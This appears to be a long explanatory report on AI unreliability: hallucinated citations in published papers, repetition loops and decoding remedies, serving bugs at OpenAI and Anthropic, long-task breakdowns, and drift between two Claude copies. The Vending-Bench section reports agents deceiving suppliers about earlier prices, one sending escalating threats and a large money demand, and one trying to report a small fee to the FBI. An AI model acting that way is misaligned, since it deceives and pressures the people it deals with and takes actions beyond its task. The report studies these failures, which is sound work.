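Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, however often they are asked. Full Fact's earlier trial can't give one either. Over five months, Full Fact asked chatbots about claims its reporters were checking, many of them about fake or mislabelled images, and found 39 major errors. The trial's count lacks the total number of answers, and the questions came from breaking stories, which chatbots handle badly.

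OpenAI and Google also objected to how Full Fact had accessed the models in that trial. Full Fact used the developer interface, which OpenAI said was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. Full Fact replied that nobody outside the companies can tell which version a member of the public is using. Both sides have a point, so it is best to test the exact model, settings and tools that will be used.

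### Invented citations in published papers

Benchmarks measure how often models hallucinate in tests. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to find out how much hallucinated material ends up in papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles.

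The researchers searched for each title in two large indexes of academic work and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove entries that were probably not academic works, such as web pages. After they tried again to extract the titles, 1.54% of references remained unmatched, and they searched for those in Google Scholar.

Some real references can't be matched to a record because they contain typing errors or cite works that are in no index. This was also true before ChatGPT. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, so Zhao and colleagues used the earlier level as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

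Zhao and colleagues estimate a total of 146,932 invented citations for 2025. They reached this figure statistically, without identifying each fabrication. Their data end in August, so the total assumes that the trend continued until December. But the method only looks for titles that don't exist, so it misses real papers cited for things they don't say, which Zhao and colleagues consider the more common problem.

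Another audit shows how much the method matters. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares Zhao and colleagues' work with a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who checked about 97.1 million references in PubMed Central and found 4,046 fabricated ones. That is roughly one in 24,000, whereas Zhao and colleagues' figure for August 2025 is one in 370. The *Lancet* study includes earlier years, when fabrications were rarer. It also checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers, which an invented reference may well lack.

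Moderation and peer review did not stop most of the invented citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. In a set of bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented citations remained after peer review.

### Better models and more invented citations

Hallucination rates from older studies may no longer apply to current models. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) cites a study on AI therapy that tested GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, many of which were outdated by the time people read about the study.

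Improving models are compatible with a growing number of invented citations, because the two measurements have different denominators. A laboratory test divides invented references by the references a model suggests. The audit divides them by all the references in print. The second rate is roughly a product:

share of references that models supply × share of those that are invented × share of inventions that authors fail to remove

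Suppose models supply 2% of references, 40% of those are invented, and authors overlook 20% of the invented ones. Then 0.16% of printed references are invented. Now suppose better models invent only 5% of the references they supply, but they supply 20% of all references and authors overlook 40% of the invented ones. The share of printed references that are invented rises to 0.4%, two and a half times what it was, even though the models' own rate of invention is eight times lower.

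These numbers are made up, but the audit provides evidence for the mechanism. In experiments between 2023 and 2025, models invented 19.9% to 91.4% of the references they suggested. These rates are far higher than those in papers, so authors must either use few of the suggestions or remove most of the false ones. Subfields of arXiv with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more invented citations. The steepest rise in invented citations began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tools that search for sources and insert citations automatically may be responsible.

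Smaller studies also found increases. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with at least one invented citation at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference to 17 in the 2026 proceedings. These findings don't rule out a more recent decline, because the large audit ends in August 2025 and a paper can contain references that an older model suggested months before publication.

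### When a model does the grading

People graded some of these tests and software graded others. Full Fact's staff annotated the chatbots' answers by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* also checked its candidates by hand, and conservatively confirmed only 30 of 464 as invented. An automatic count of the candidates would have been more than fifteen times as high.

The large citation audit used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, only to filter the references, and the researchers manually checked many of the unmatched ones. If the model wrongly keeps the same share of web pages every year, subtracting the baseline also removes that error from the excess.

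HalluHard depends much more on its automatic judge, which searches the web repeatedly and reads the full text of sources to see whether they support a claim. If the judge can't find the evidence for a true statement, it may count the statement as a hallucination. AA-Omniscience may instead have errors in its questions, because Artificial Analysis had an agent based on a language model write them. If the agent misread its source, a model that gave the right answer would lose a point. Forum AI graded the chatbots with its own model, which it built with advice from experts on foreign affairs and geopolitics. Expert advice may improve a grader, but measuring how often it is wrong requires comparing its grades with people's.

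Such errors matter most when hallucinations are rare. If r is the true share of wrong answers, m the grader's miss rate and f its false alarm rate, the measured rate is

r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

If a grader misses 10% of hallucinations (m) and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers (f), a true hallucination rate of 30% is measured as 30.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. But a true rate of 2% is measured as 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the answers flagged as hallucinations are correct. A tester who has measured m and f on a hand-graded sample of the same kind of answers can calculate the true rate as r = (measured rate − f)/(1 − m − f). Without that sample, a published rate of a few per cent could mostly reflect the grader's mistakes.

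## Why models get stuck repeating themselves, and how to detect and stop it

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, gave a language model the opening of an encyclopedia article about a crater on the Moon. With greedy decoding, the model soon wrote that the crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then kept repeating that sentence. Simple imitation can't explain this, because only about 0.02% of the sentences in the model's training text repeat the previous sentence.

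### Each repetition makes the next one more likely

The researchers repeated a sentence up to 100 times, fed the result to the model, and recorded the probability of every token. With "I love oranges", for example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after a single "I love" with its probability when the context already contains the whole sentence once, twice or fifty times.

A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. The probabilities then kept rising with almost every further copy until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. It also occurred with strings of random words, so it doesn't depend on the sentence making sense. But the probabilities rose faster and ended higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces sentences of this kind, so a model is especially prone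 to repeating its own output.

That model had 750 million parameters and is now very old. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) repeated the measurement on eleven newer open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and found the same steep rise over the first few copies. Researchers usually attribute this rise to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever came next there. Removing this ability would be a poor fix, because a model needs it to quote a document or to spell a name the same way twice.

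### Getting into a loop and staying in it

Why a loop starts and why it continues are separate questions, and the second is easier to treat exactly. Suppose that the probability of producing one more complete copy is always Q. The probability of at least m more copies is then Qᵐ, and the average number of further copies is

Q/(1 − Q)

If the model repeats a sentence with probability Q each time, a loop lasts 10 copies on average when Q is 0.9, counting the current one, and 100 when Q is 0.99. Q is the product of the probabilities of repeating each token in the sentence. For a 20-token sentence, a probability of 99.5% per token gives a Q of about 0.9, and 99.95% gives about 0.99. An increase of 0.45 percentage points per token therefore makes the loop about ten times as long.

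Self-reinforcement means that Q rises as the loop goes on. Suppose the chance of escape is 10% at the first copy and halves with each copy after that. Multiplying the chances of continuing (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on) gives about 0.81, so about four in five such loops would never end. In real models the probabilities level off, so a loop does end eventually if the software samples from all tokens, though it may take a while. After 200 copies, the typical chance of escape per copy in Chen and Wang's measurements ranged from one in ten for Llama 3.2 3B to about one in 6,000 for Qwen3-8B.

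Common sampling settings can make it impossible for a model to leave a loop. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 (top-p 0.9) keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as it takes for their combined probability to reach 90%. If the next token of the loop has a probability of 92%, it is the only one kept, and the model loses the 8% chance it would otherwise have of leaving the loop at that point. Chen and Wang call a loop locked when this is true of every token in the repeated passage. Top-p 0.9 locked 71% to 100% of their test passages, depending on the model, while plain sampling locked none.

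Truncation is not the main cause in practice, though. When Chen and Wang switched it off but kept a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B still looped until it hit the length limit in 53 of 360 attempts at structured output, compared with 59 under the settings its developers recommend. Even if a loop would end after 10,000 tokens, a user with a limit of 3,000 would never see it end.

### What starts a loop

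Greedy and low-temperature decoding contribute to repetition because they rarely pick the unlikely token that would lead elsewhere. The training data also matter. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, linked repetition in models' output to repetition in their training text. Pipis and colleagues have some evidence that very little is needed, so even the 0.02% of repeated sentences in Xu and colleagues' training text could be enough to matter. They trained a small model on an artificial task, walking through a graph to a goal. In one version, one training example in a thousand went back and forth between the same two points. The model behaved normally at first, but once it had started to go back and forth, its probability of continuing climbed towards 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

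Other researchers look for causes inside the model, and Chen and Wang cite two examples from 2025. *Understanding the Repeat Curse*, by Yao and colleagues, approaches repetition through internal features of the kind described earlier for known and unknown names. In *Repetitions Are Not All Alike*, Mahaut and Franzon argue that different mechanisms sustain repetition. If Mahaut and Franzon are right, two loops that look the same may need different fixes.

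Looping also depends on the task. With recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of Chen and Wang's structured tasks, such as JSON, tables, logs and lists, and in none of the prose tasks. Llama 3.1 8B looped in 16% of the structured tasks and 7% of the prose tasks. Developers often ask a checker for its verdict in a structured format like these.

### Loops in reasoning models

Looping became less of a problem as models grew and their training data improved, but reasoning models brought it back. Their chains of thought are full of restating, backtracking and starting again, and a model can repeat these steps indefinitely.

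Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but its teacher, the model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. A student that had learned perfectly from its teacher would loop no more often than the teacher, so the researchers concluded that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

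They describe two ways such errors produce loops. They call the first risk aversion. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. The student has learned to restate facts, but it can't tell the correct step from four other plausible ones. Training then leads it to spread the 0.7 evenly, which gives each of the five steps 0.14. Restating the fact, at 0.3, is now the most likely action, so greedy decoding picks it every time.

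In this example, raising the temperature makes the student repeat itself less, but the student remains much less likely than the teacher to take the correct step. By the earlier formula for converting scores into probabilities, the student restates the fact 90% of the time at temperature 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1. Even at temperature 1, it takes the correct step with a probability of only 0.14, compared with 0.7 for the teacher. In a version of the graph task built along these lines, the trained model needed 67 steps on average at temperature 1, while a perfect learner would have needed 25. This is why Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap.

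The second mechanism needs only small errors, provided they persist. In another version of the graph task, the correct behaviour was to pick one of five paths at random, then go back and pick again if it was a dead end. The trained model's probabilities were close to the ideal 20% each, but it tended to slightly favour the same path on each visit. With greedy decoding it therefore kept choosing the same dead end, and it reached the goal only 44% of the time. At higher temperatures it succeeded about 99% of the time and took no longer than a perfect learner. The model's second choice also tended to stay the same between visits, even though greedy decoding never selects it, so self-reinforcement alone is not enough to explain the persistence.

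Something similar happened when OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made a mistake in the test for divisibility by 11 and ran into a contradiction. This time the model detected that something was wrong and started again, but it repeated the same mistake over several attempts.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of decimal places and logical paradoxes. It distinguishes numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. Numerical loops occurred in models of every type, but statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. The commercial models looped less often. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now more than a year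 old, looped on about 5% of these problems and on none of the AIME 2025 problems.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and a model's size, which seems to contradict the contest results, but their figures partly resolve this. Between the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, statement loops fell from 10% to 4% of the problems while numerical loops rose from 19% to 26%, so the total hardly changed. Statement loops also became rarer with size in the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Larger models probably get stuck less often in verbal reasoning, but size seems to offer little protection against endless decimal expansions. Distillation doesn't always increase looping, since a newer distilled model built on Qwen3-8B looped about half as often as Qwen3-8B itself.

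### Detecting a loop, before or after it starts

Ordinary software can easily find a loop that repeats the same words, without a second model. Chen and Wang's detector looks for a span of at least 4 tokens that occurs at least 5 times in a row and covers at least 60 tokens in total. In the same 1,780 outputs, this rule found 233 loops, a looser one (3 times, 30 tokens) found 309, and a stricter one (10 times, 150 tokens) found 169. Because the count depends on the thresholds, loop rates from different papers are hard to compare. Loose rules may also catch legitimate repetition, such as the chorus of a song.

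A detector that looks for repeated words will miss a model that keeps saying the same thing in different words. Duan and colleagues found that meaning began to repeat before text did. They took the model's internal state for each sentence and sorted the states into 200 groups. Before a statement loop, the sentences still differed in wording, but their states were already cycling through the same few groups. Words such as "But" and "Wait" also became unusually frequent.

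Their early warning is based on this change. A simple classifier gives each sentence i a score xᵢ, which is higher the more the model's internal state resembles the state in a loop. A running total then accumulates the evidence:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning. Suppose r is 0.2 and six sentences score 0.1, 0.9, 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The total after each sentence is 0, 0.7, 0.5, 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6. The single high score in the second sentence has little effect, but the run of high scores at the end raises the total quickly. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. If the threshold is 1.5 and two sentences are enough, it goes off at the sixth sentence.

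Across eight models, the method detected 64% to 76% of statement loops in advance, typically 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the text began to repeat. It also falsely flagged 24% to 34% of normal runs. Half of the test runs contained loops, but the share would be far lower in ordinary use. If 5% of runs loop, and the method detects 75% of those and falsely flags 30% of the others, then 1,000 runs produce about 38 correct alarms and 285 false ones. That is accurate enough to justify a minor change, such as a higher temperature for the next few sentences, but not to justify stopping the run. The method also requires access to the model's internal states, which users of commercial models don't have.

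### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies change how the software picks the next token. The simplest is to raise the temperature, which many developers of reasoning models recommend to reduce repetition. But in Duan and colleagues' tests, numerical loops persisted even at temperature 1, and more randomness also produces more wrong tokens.

Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount, however often the token has occurred. Chen and Wang prove that a fixed amount can make locking harder but cannot prevent it. With top-p 0.9, a penalty of 2 raises the probability at which a token locks from 90% to 98.5%, and deep in a loop the repeated token's probability easily exceeds that. A frequency penalty grows with each occurrence, so it ends loops if it counts over the whole text. But it also penalizes common words and punctuation,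 and some software counts only the last 64 tokens by default, which caps the penalty.

A stricter method, n-gram blocking, forbids any sequence of n tokens from occurring twice. This prevents long loops, but it also prevents accurate quotation. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the method was applied to Llama 3 70B, accuracy on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics fell by ten percentage points or more.

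Their own method, DRY (short for the title), penalises a token only if it would continue a passage that has already occurred. If the last n tokens match an earlier passage, the token that came next in that passage loses

0.8 × 1.75ⁿ⁻²

from its score, with the usual settings and for n of at least 2. For a match of 5 tokens the penalty is 4.3, which divides the token's odds by about 70. For 10 tokens it is 70, which in effect rules the token out. DRY cut the share of tokens that continued a repeated passage of four or more tokens by 47%, from 12.4% to 6.5%. Random changes to the scores, made equally often, had almost no effect, so the gain does come from matching passages. Weidmann invented DRY, so the independent test by Chen and Wang is particularly useful.

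Chen and Wang found that DRY fails to stop some repetition. To protect formatting, it stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. If a repeated JSON record never has more than six tokens between two such marks, the match never exceeds five tokens and the penalty never exceeds 4.3, even after a thousand copies. They tested this by inserting a colon at regular intervals into ordinary sentences. Of the passages that were locked without DRY, 61% stayed locked with it when the colons were six tokens apart, and 0.2% when they were eight apart.

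They propose a count term, an extra penalty that triples each time the same continuation recurs after the same 24 tokens, whatever punctuation is in between. The results below come from 360 attempts at structured output per model and setting:

| Setting | Loops that ran to the length limit: Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B | Share of requested items delivered: Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 59, 54 | 34%, 66% |
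| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24, 0 | 40%, 47% |
| Frequency penalty over the whole text | 6, 7 | 40%, 43% |
| DRY | 31, 32 | 41%, 72% |
| DRY with the count term | 0, 0 | 38%, 73% |
| Count term alone | 0, 0 | 36%, 67% |

Setting the temperature to 1 eliminated all of Llama's endless loops, but the model then produced less than half of what the prompts asked for. Counting only loops would have missed this shortfall.

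The table also leaves out DRY's effect on reasoning. Weidmann and colleagues reported no loss of ability on Llama 3 70B. Chen and Wang, on their two smaller models, found that DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Part of the difference comes from how far back DRY looks for matches. With the shorter range that Weidmann and colleagues used, Qwen3-4B recovered 5 points on the harder set but was still 9 points below its normal accuracy. The rest may be due to the size of the models or the difficulty of the problems. DRY lowers accuracy because it penalises repetition, and a derivation has to repeat the same expressions from line to line. In one case, DRY led the model to give (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer after it had correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2).

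DRY also interferes with copying that the user has asked for. When the task was to repeat a given text word for word, the success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%. In other tasks that required copying a fixed note into every record, the models put extra spaces into the later copies, which avoided the match but spoiled the copy. DRY may cause the same problem in a checker, because a critic that has to quote the faulty sentence is also copying text. The count term alone avoided nearly all the loss in mathematics and about half of the loss in copying, but it let more short loops through than the combination did.

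Changing the model itself would be more thorough. Xu and colleagues fill a training example with copies of one sentence and train the model to give each copy a lower probability than the last. If the target factor is 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. This reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting normal text, but they tested it on models that predate reasoning models. For reasoning models, Pipis and colleagues suggest making the teacher's examples easier for small student models to learn from. They also found that the second kind of loop disappeared from the graph task under greedy decoding when the training examples slightly favoured paths not yet tried. It is not yet known whether that works in a full-sized model.

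### When the checker gets stuck

A checker that loops until it reaches the length limit returns no verdict, but the software around it still has to handle the answer being checked. If nobody planned for this case, the outcome depends on how the code happens to be written. For example, a program that holds back an answer only when it finds the word "incorrect" in the checker's output will pass every answer the checker got stuck on.

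Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 answers are wrong. When the checker reaches a verdict, it passes 10% of the wrong answers and flags 5% of the correct ones. It reaches no verdict on 5% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. An imbalance like this is plausible, because hard problems cause both errors and loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest contest problems and 13% of the easiest.

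If answers without a verdict pass by default, 20 wrong answers get through that way and another 8 get through because the checker misjudged them, so the real miss rate is 28%. If answers without a verdict are flagged by default, only the 8 get through, but the number of correct answers held back rises from about 43 to 88. A tester who leaves the missing verdicts out of the statistics will report a miss rate of 10% in both cases.

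A model can also fail to give a verdict because it reaches its token limit while still reasoning, and a setting meant to prevent loops, such as DRY, can make this more common. In one of Chen and Wang's experiments, which used tasks with known answers and a limit of 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B ran out of space before answering in 24% of attempts without DRY and 38% with it. Only three of those 720 attempts contained a loop, and in most of the failures the model was still reasoning. The tasks weren't checking tasks, so the percentages won't carry over to a real checker, but any reasoning model with a tight limit can run out of space in the same way.

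If a checker gets stuck in a loop and gives no verdict, it makes sense to run it again with a higher temperature, a larger output limit or a different model. Under greedy decoding and fixed conditions, the same input leads to the same loop. If the second attempt also fails, the answer should go to a person or at least be marked as unchecked. The log should record "no verdict" as a separate outcome, and a test on answers known to be right or wrong should report how often it occurs for each group.

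## Erratic behaviour in long tasks and in conversations between models

In late August 2025, a few people who asked Claude a question in English got an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the software running the model had occasionally given a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in such an answer, while the model itself had not changed.

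Erratic output can also come from the product built around a model, from a long task that goes wrong, or from a conversation that drifts. The cause determines who can fix the problem and affects whether a second model would notice it. Only the provider can repair its servers, but anyone who runs an agent can limit the length of a task or the number of times a reviewer sends work back.

### Faults in serving

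Serving means running a trained model to answer users' requests. It includes the step that turns the model's scores into probabilities and picks a token, so a bug in that step can cause bad output even when the model itself is sound.

The best-known case is from February 2024, when ChatGPT mixed Spanish with English, made up words and repeated phrases, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2024). OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to an optimisation that produced incorrect results on some graphics chip configurations. The software chose slightly wrong numbers for tokens, so its words made no sense. OpenAI identified the problem within minutes of announcing an investigation and had the service working normally the next day. Its account doesn't explain why testing had missed the fault.

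Anthropic's faults took weeks to find because most answers were unaffected. There were three of them, and they overlapped:

- A routing error, which began on 5 August 2025, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load.
- A misconfiguration on 25 August produced the Thai and Chinese characters, as well as obvious syntax errors in code.
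- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for a chip, sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

The customer-service agent from the beginning of this report shows what the compiler bug could do. At temperature 1, the agent takes the sensible action, looking up the order, with a probability of 63.7%, and denies the request with a probability of 1.9%. If the software drops the most probable token, the agent can no longer look up the order. The other three tokens then share all the probability, and the chance of a refusal rises to 5.2% (1.9/36.3).

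Anthropic had already seen the most probable token disappear in December 2024 and had added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The bug appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

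Benchmarks are a poor way to find such faults. Even if the routing error had made every affected answer wrong, it would at first have lowered a score by at most 0.8 percentage points. The standard error for a model with 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions is about 1.3 points, so the drop would have been too small to distinguish from noise. Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, so these did not show up in the tests, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Some users had a much worse experience than the average suggests, because a conversation that had reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

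A checker or a few lines of ordinary code would detect Thai characters in an English answer, and Anthropic has since added such a test before deployment. The routing error is harder to detect because its only visible sign is a worse answer. If the checker runs on the same faulty servers, its judgments may be unreliable too.

### Faults in the product around the model

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three product changes made between 4 March and 16 April. Anthropic had reduced the default amount of reasoning, told the model to keep its answers short, and introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning.

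The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it did so on every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had taken its previous steps, so it appeared forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Users could easily have mistaken this software bug for a defect in the model.

Several human and automated reviews had passed the faulty code. Anthropic later ran its review tool on the same changes with two models. Given access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that the choice of model and the code it can see both matter, but the test covered only one bug, and testing on code known to be faulty can't show how often a model raises false alarms. Anthropic responded by giving its review tool access to more code.

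### Breakdowns in long tasks

The agent that tried to report a $2 fee to the FBI came from Vending-Bench, a simulation built by the company Andon Labs. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders goods by email and sets prices. A second agent does the physical work, such as stocking the machine. Each step is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and compared its average result with its worst:

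| | Average net worth at the end | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 |

Sonnet's worst result, $476, came from the run with the FBI. Sonnet sold nothing in that run, but it lost only $24 because it soon stopped doing business. Its final balance was therefore higher than Haiku's average. *AutoVend* notes that final results of this kind reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails, so someone has to read the logs.

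Many of the breakdowns in the logs began when an agent tried to restock the machine before the goods had arrived. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent ordered the restocking that morning, but the goods came later in the day. Waiting for the delivery notice would have solved the problem, but the agents treated the failure as a crisis. In one run, o3-mini began to write out the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for the remaining 1,300 or so messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived; it had checked the inventory only once, before the delivery. It sent daily threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50.

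Agents rarely recovered, but one based on Gemini 2.0 Flash did. After declaring that its business had failed, it spent hundreds of messages on complaints and stories about itself. It then noticed the date on an old email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

A full context does not seem to be the main reason the agents failed, though the samples are small. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, but they could also save notes. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its context had filled up, and across nine models the date sales stopped was barely correlated with the date the context filled up (r = 0.17). In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger context did worse than agents with a smaller one. A false belief about a delivery fits the logs better, and a checker with access to the inventory could correct it.

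The models in that table are old, and current ones get very different results. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The leading models kept using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year. They still have a lot of room to improve, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

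The two versions are not directly comparable, because the new one has better note-taking and reminder tools and clearer scoring. Five runs per model are also too few to rule out occasional breakdowns, since a model that breaks down in one run in ten would have a 59% chance of completing all five without a breakdown. The spectacular failures of early 2025 seem to be gone from the best models, but the leaderboard is not enough evidence that breakdowns are rare.

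Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79, then told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly the reduced amounts. This deception serves the agent's goal of making money, so it is not erratic behaviour as defined here. It is also harder to spot than a breakdown, because the email reads like ordinary negotiation and a checker would need the purchase records to find the lie.

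### Self-criticism after repeated rejection

In 2025, screenshots of Google's Gemini insulting itself after it had failed at a task spread online. Screenshots can't show how common the behaviour is, but Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, measured it in nine models from five families. They gave each model problems and then rejected its answers, up to eight turns in all. Another model, a version of Claude Sonnet, scored every response for frustration from 0 to 10. A mild apology scores 1 or 2, strong expressions of distress 5 or 6, and an incoherent breakdown close to 10. (The scores describe the text and don't settle whether a model feels anything.)

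The average score of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. In one response, it wrote that it was breaking down and then repeated an unhappy emoticon more than a hundred times. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became self-critical but stayed coherent.

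Post-training seems to be the cause. *Gemma Needs Therapy*, the conference version of the study, reports that the base models of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo had similar tendencies, and that only Gemma's post-training amplified them. Soligo has said that it is hard to determine why without the details of Google's training. Gemma may be reverting to its base model's behaviour, or post-training may have created a new pattern.

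Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on only 280 pairs of responses to mathematics problems, with one response in each pair marked as preferable. The share of highly frustrated responses, measured over a broader set of tests, then fell from 35% to 0.3%. Such training could teach a model to stop expressing frustration without changing whatever causes it to abandon a task, so testers should also measure whether the model completes more of its work.

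*Gemma Gets Help*, a follow-up study, extended the test to 20 turns. Frustration had seemed to level off after eight to ten turns in the original set-up, but more extreme behaviour appeared when the rejections continued. An informal attempt to reproduce the breakdowns succeeded only when the software sampled from every token in the vocabulary. Many providers exclude improbable tokens, which may prevent breakdowns but can also leave a model stuck in a repetition loop. The behaviour seems to be absent from a newer Gemma model. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, Dhoot, Shah and Africa (2026) tried several ways to provoke it without success, and they don't know what changed.

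The test resembles automatic review, where a reviewer may send an answer back several times with little explanation. If the reviewer keeps repeating a false alarm, it will reject even correct answers from the author model. Having a person look at the case after two or three returns prevents an endless series of rejections, regardless of how the author model reacts to them.

### Two copies of the same model in conversation

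Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other without a task, and published the results in May 2025 in the model's system card, a report on its tests. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to philosophical questions about consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved to cosmic unity or similar spiritual themes. Some contained Sanskrit, and others ended in strings of emoji or empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state that conversations reach from many starting points.

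In a sample of 200 conversations of 30 turns each, every conversation contained the word "consciousness", on average about 96 times. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of the conversations in which an automated tester had given the model a specific and sometimes harmful task or role. Anthropic said it had not trained the model to behave this way and had seen similar behaviour in other Claude models.

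The system card doesn't establish a mechanism, but the set-up makes some kind of drift likely. A person talking to a model keeps adding new material to the context through their questions. When two copies of a model talk, they have the same tendencies, and each one's output becomes the other's input. If both are slightly inclined to agree warmly and to make the subject more abstract, nothing in the conversation counteracts this. Informal experiments suggest that models from other companies also settle into characteristic topics and styles after 30 or more turns, though the topics differ. The figures for Claude Opus 4 are more than a year old and don't show how often current Claude models do the same.

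People are most likely to encounter this drift when they let an author model and a checker discuss an answer until they agree. If both are copies of one model, their agreement may reflect where such conversations tend to end up. A checker has far less opportunity to drift if it gives its verdict once and works from a document or a test result.

### Measuring drift inside the model

Researchers can also look for changes of character in a model's internal states. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues had two small open models answer questions under opposite instructions, for example to be sycophantic or to avoid sycophancy. They averaged the internal states for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space. The further a state lies along it, the more of the trait the model tends to show. They did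 the same for malice and a tendency to hallucinate.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues apply the idea to the assistant character as a whole. They had three open models, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 families, play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal states. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual helpful assistant, which a consultant did much more than a ghost.

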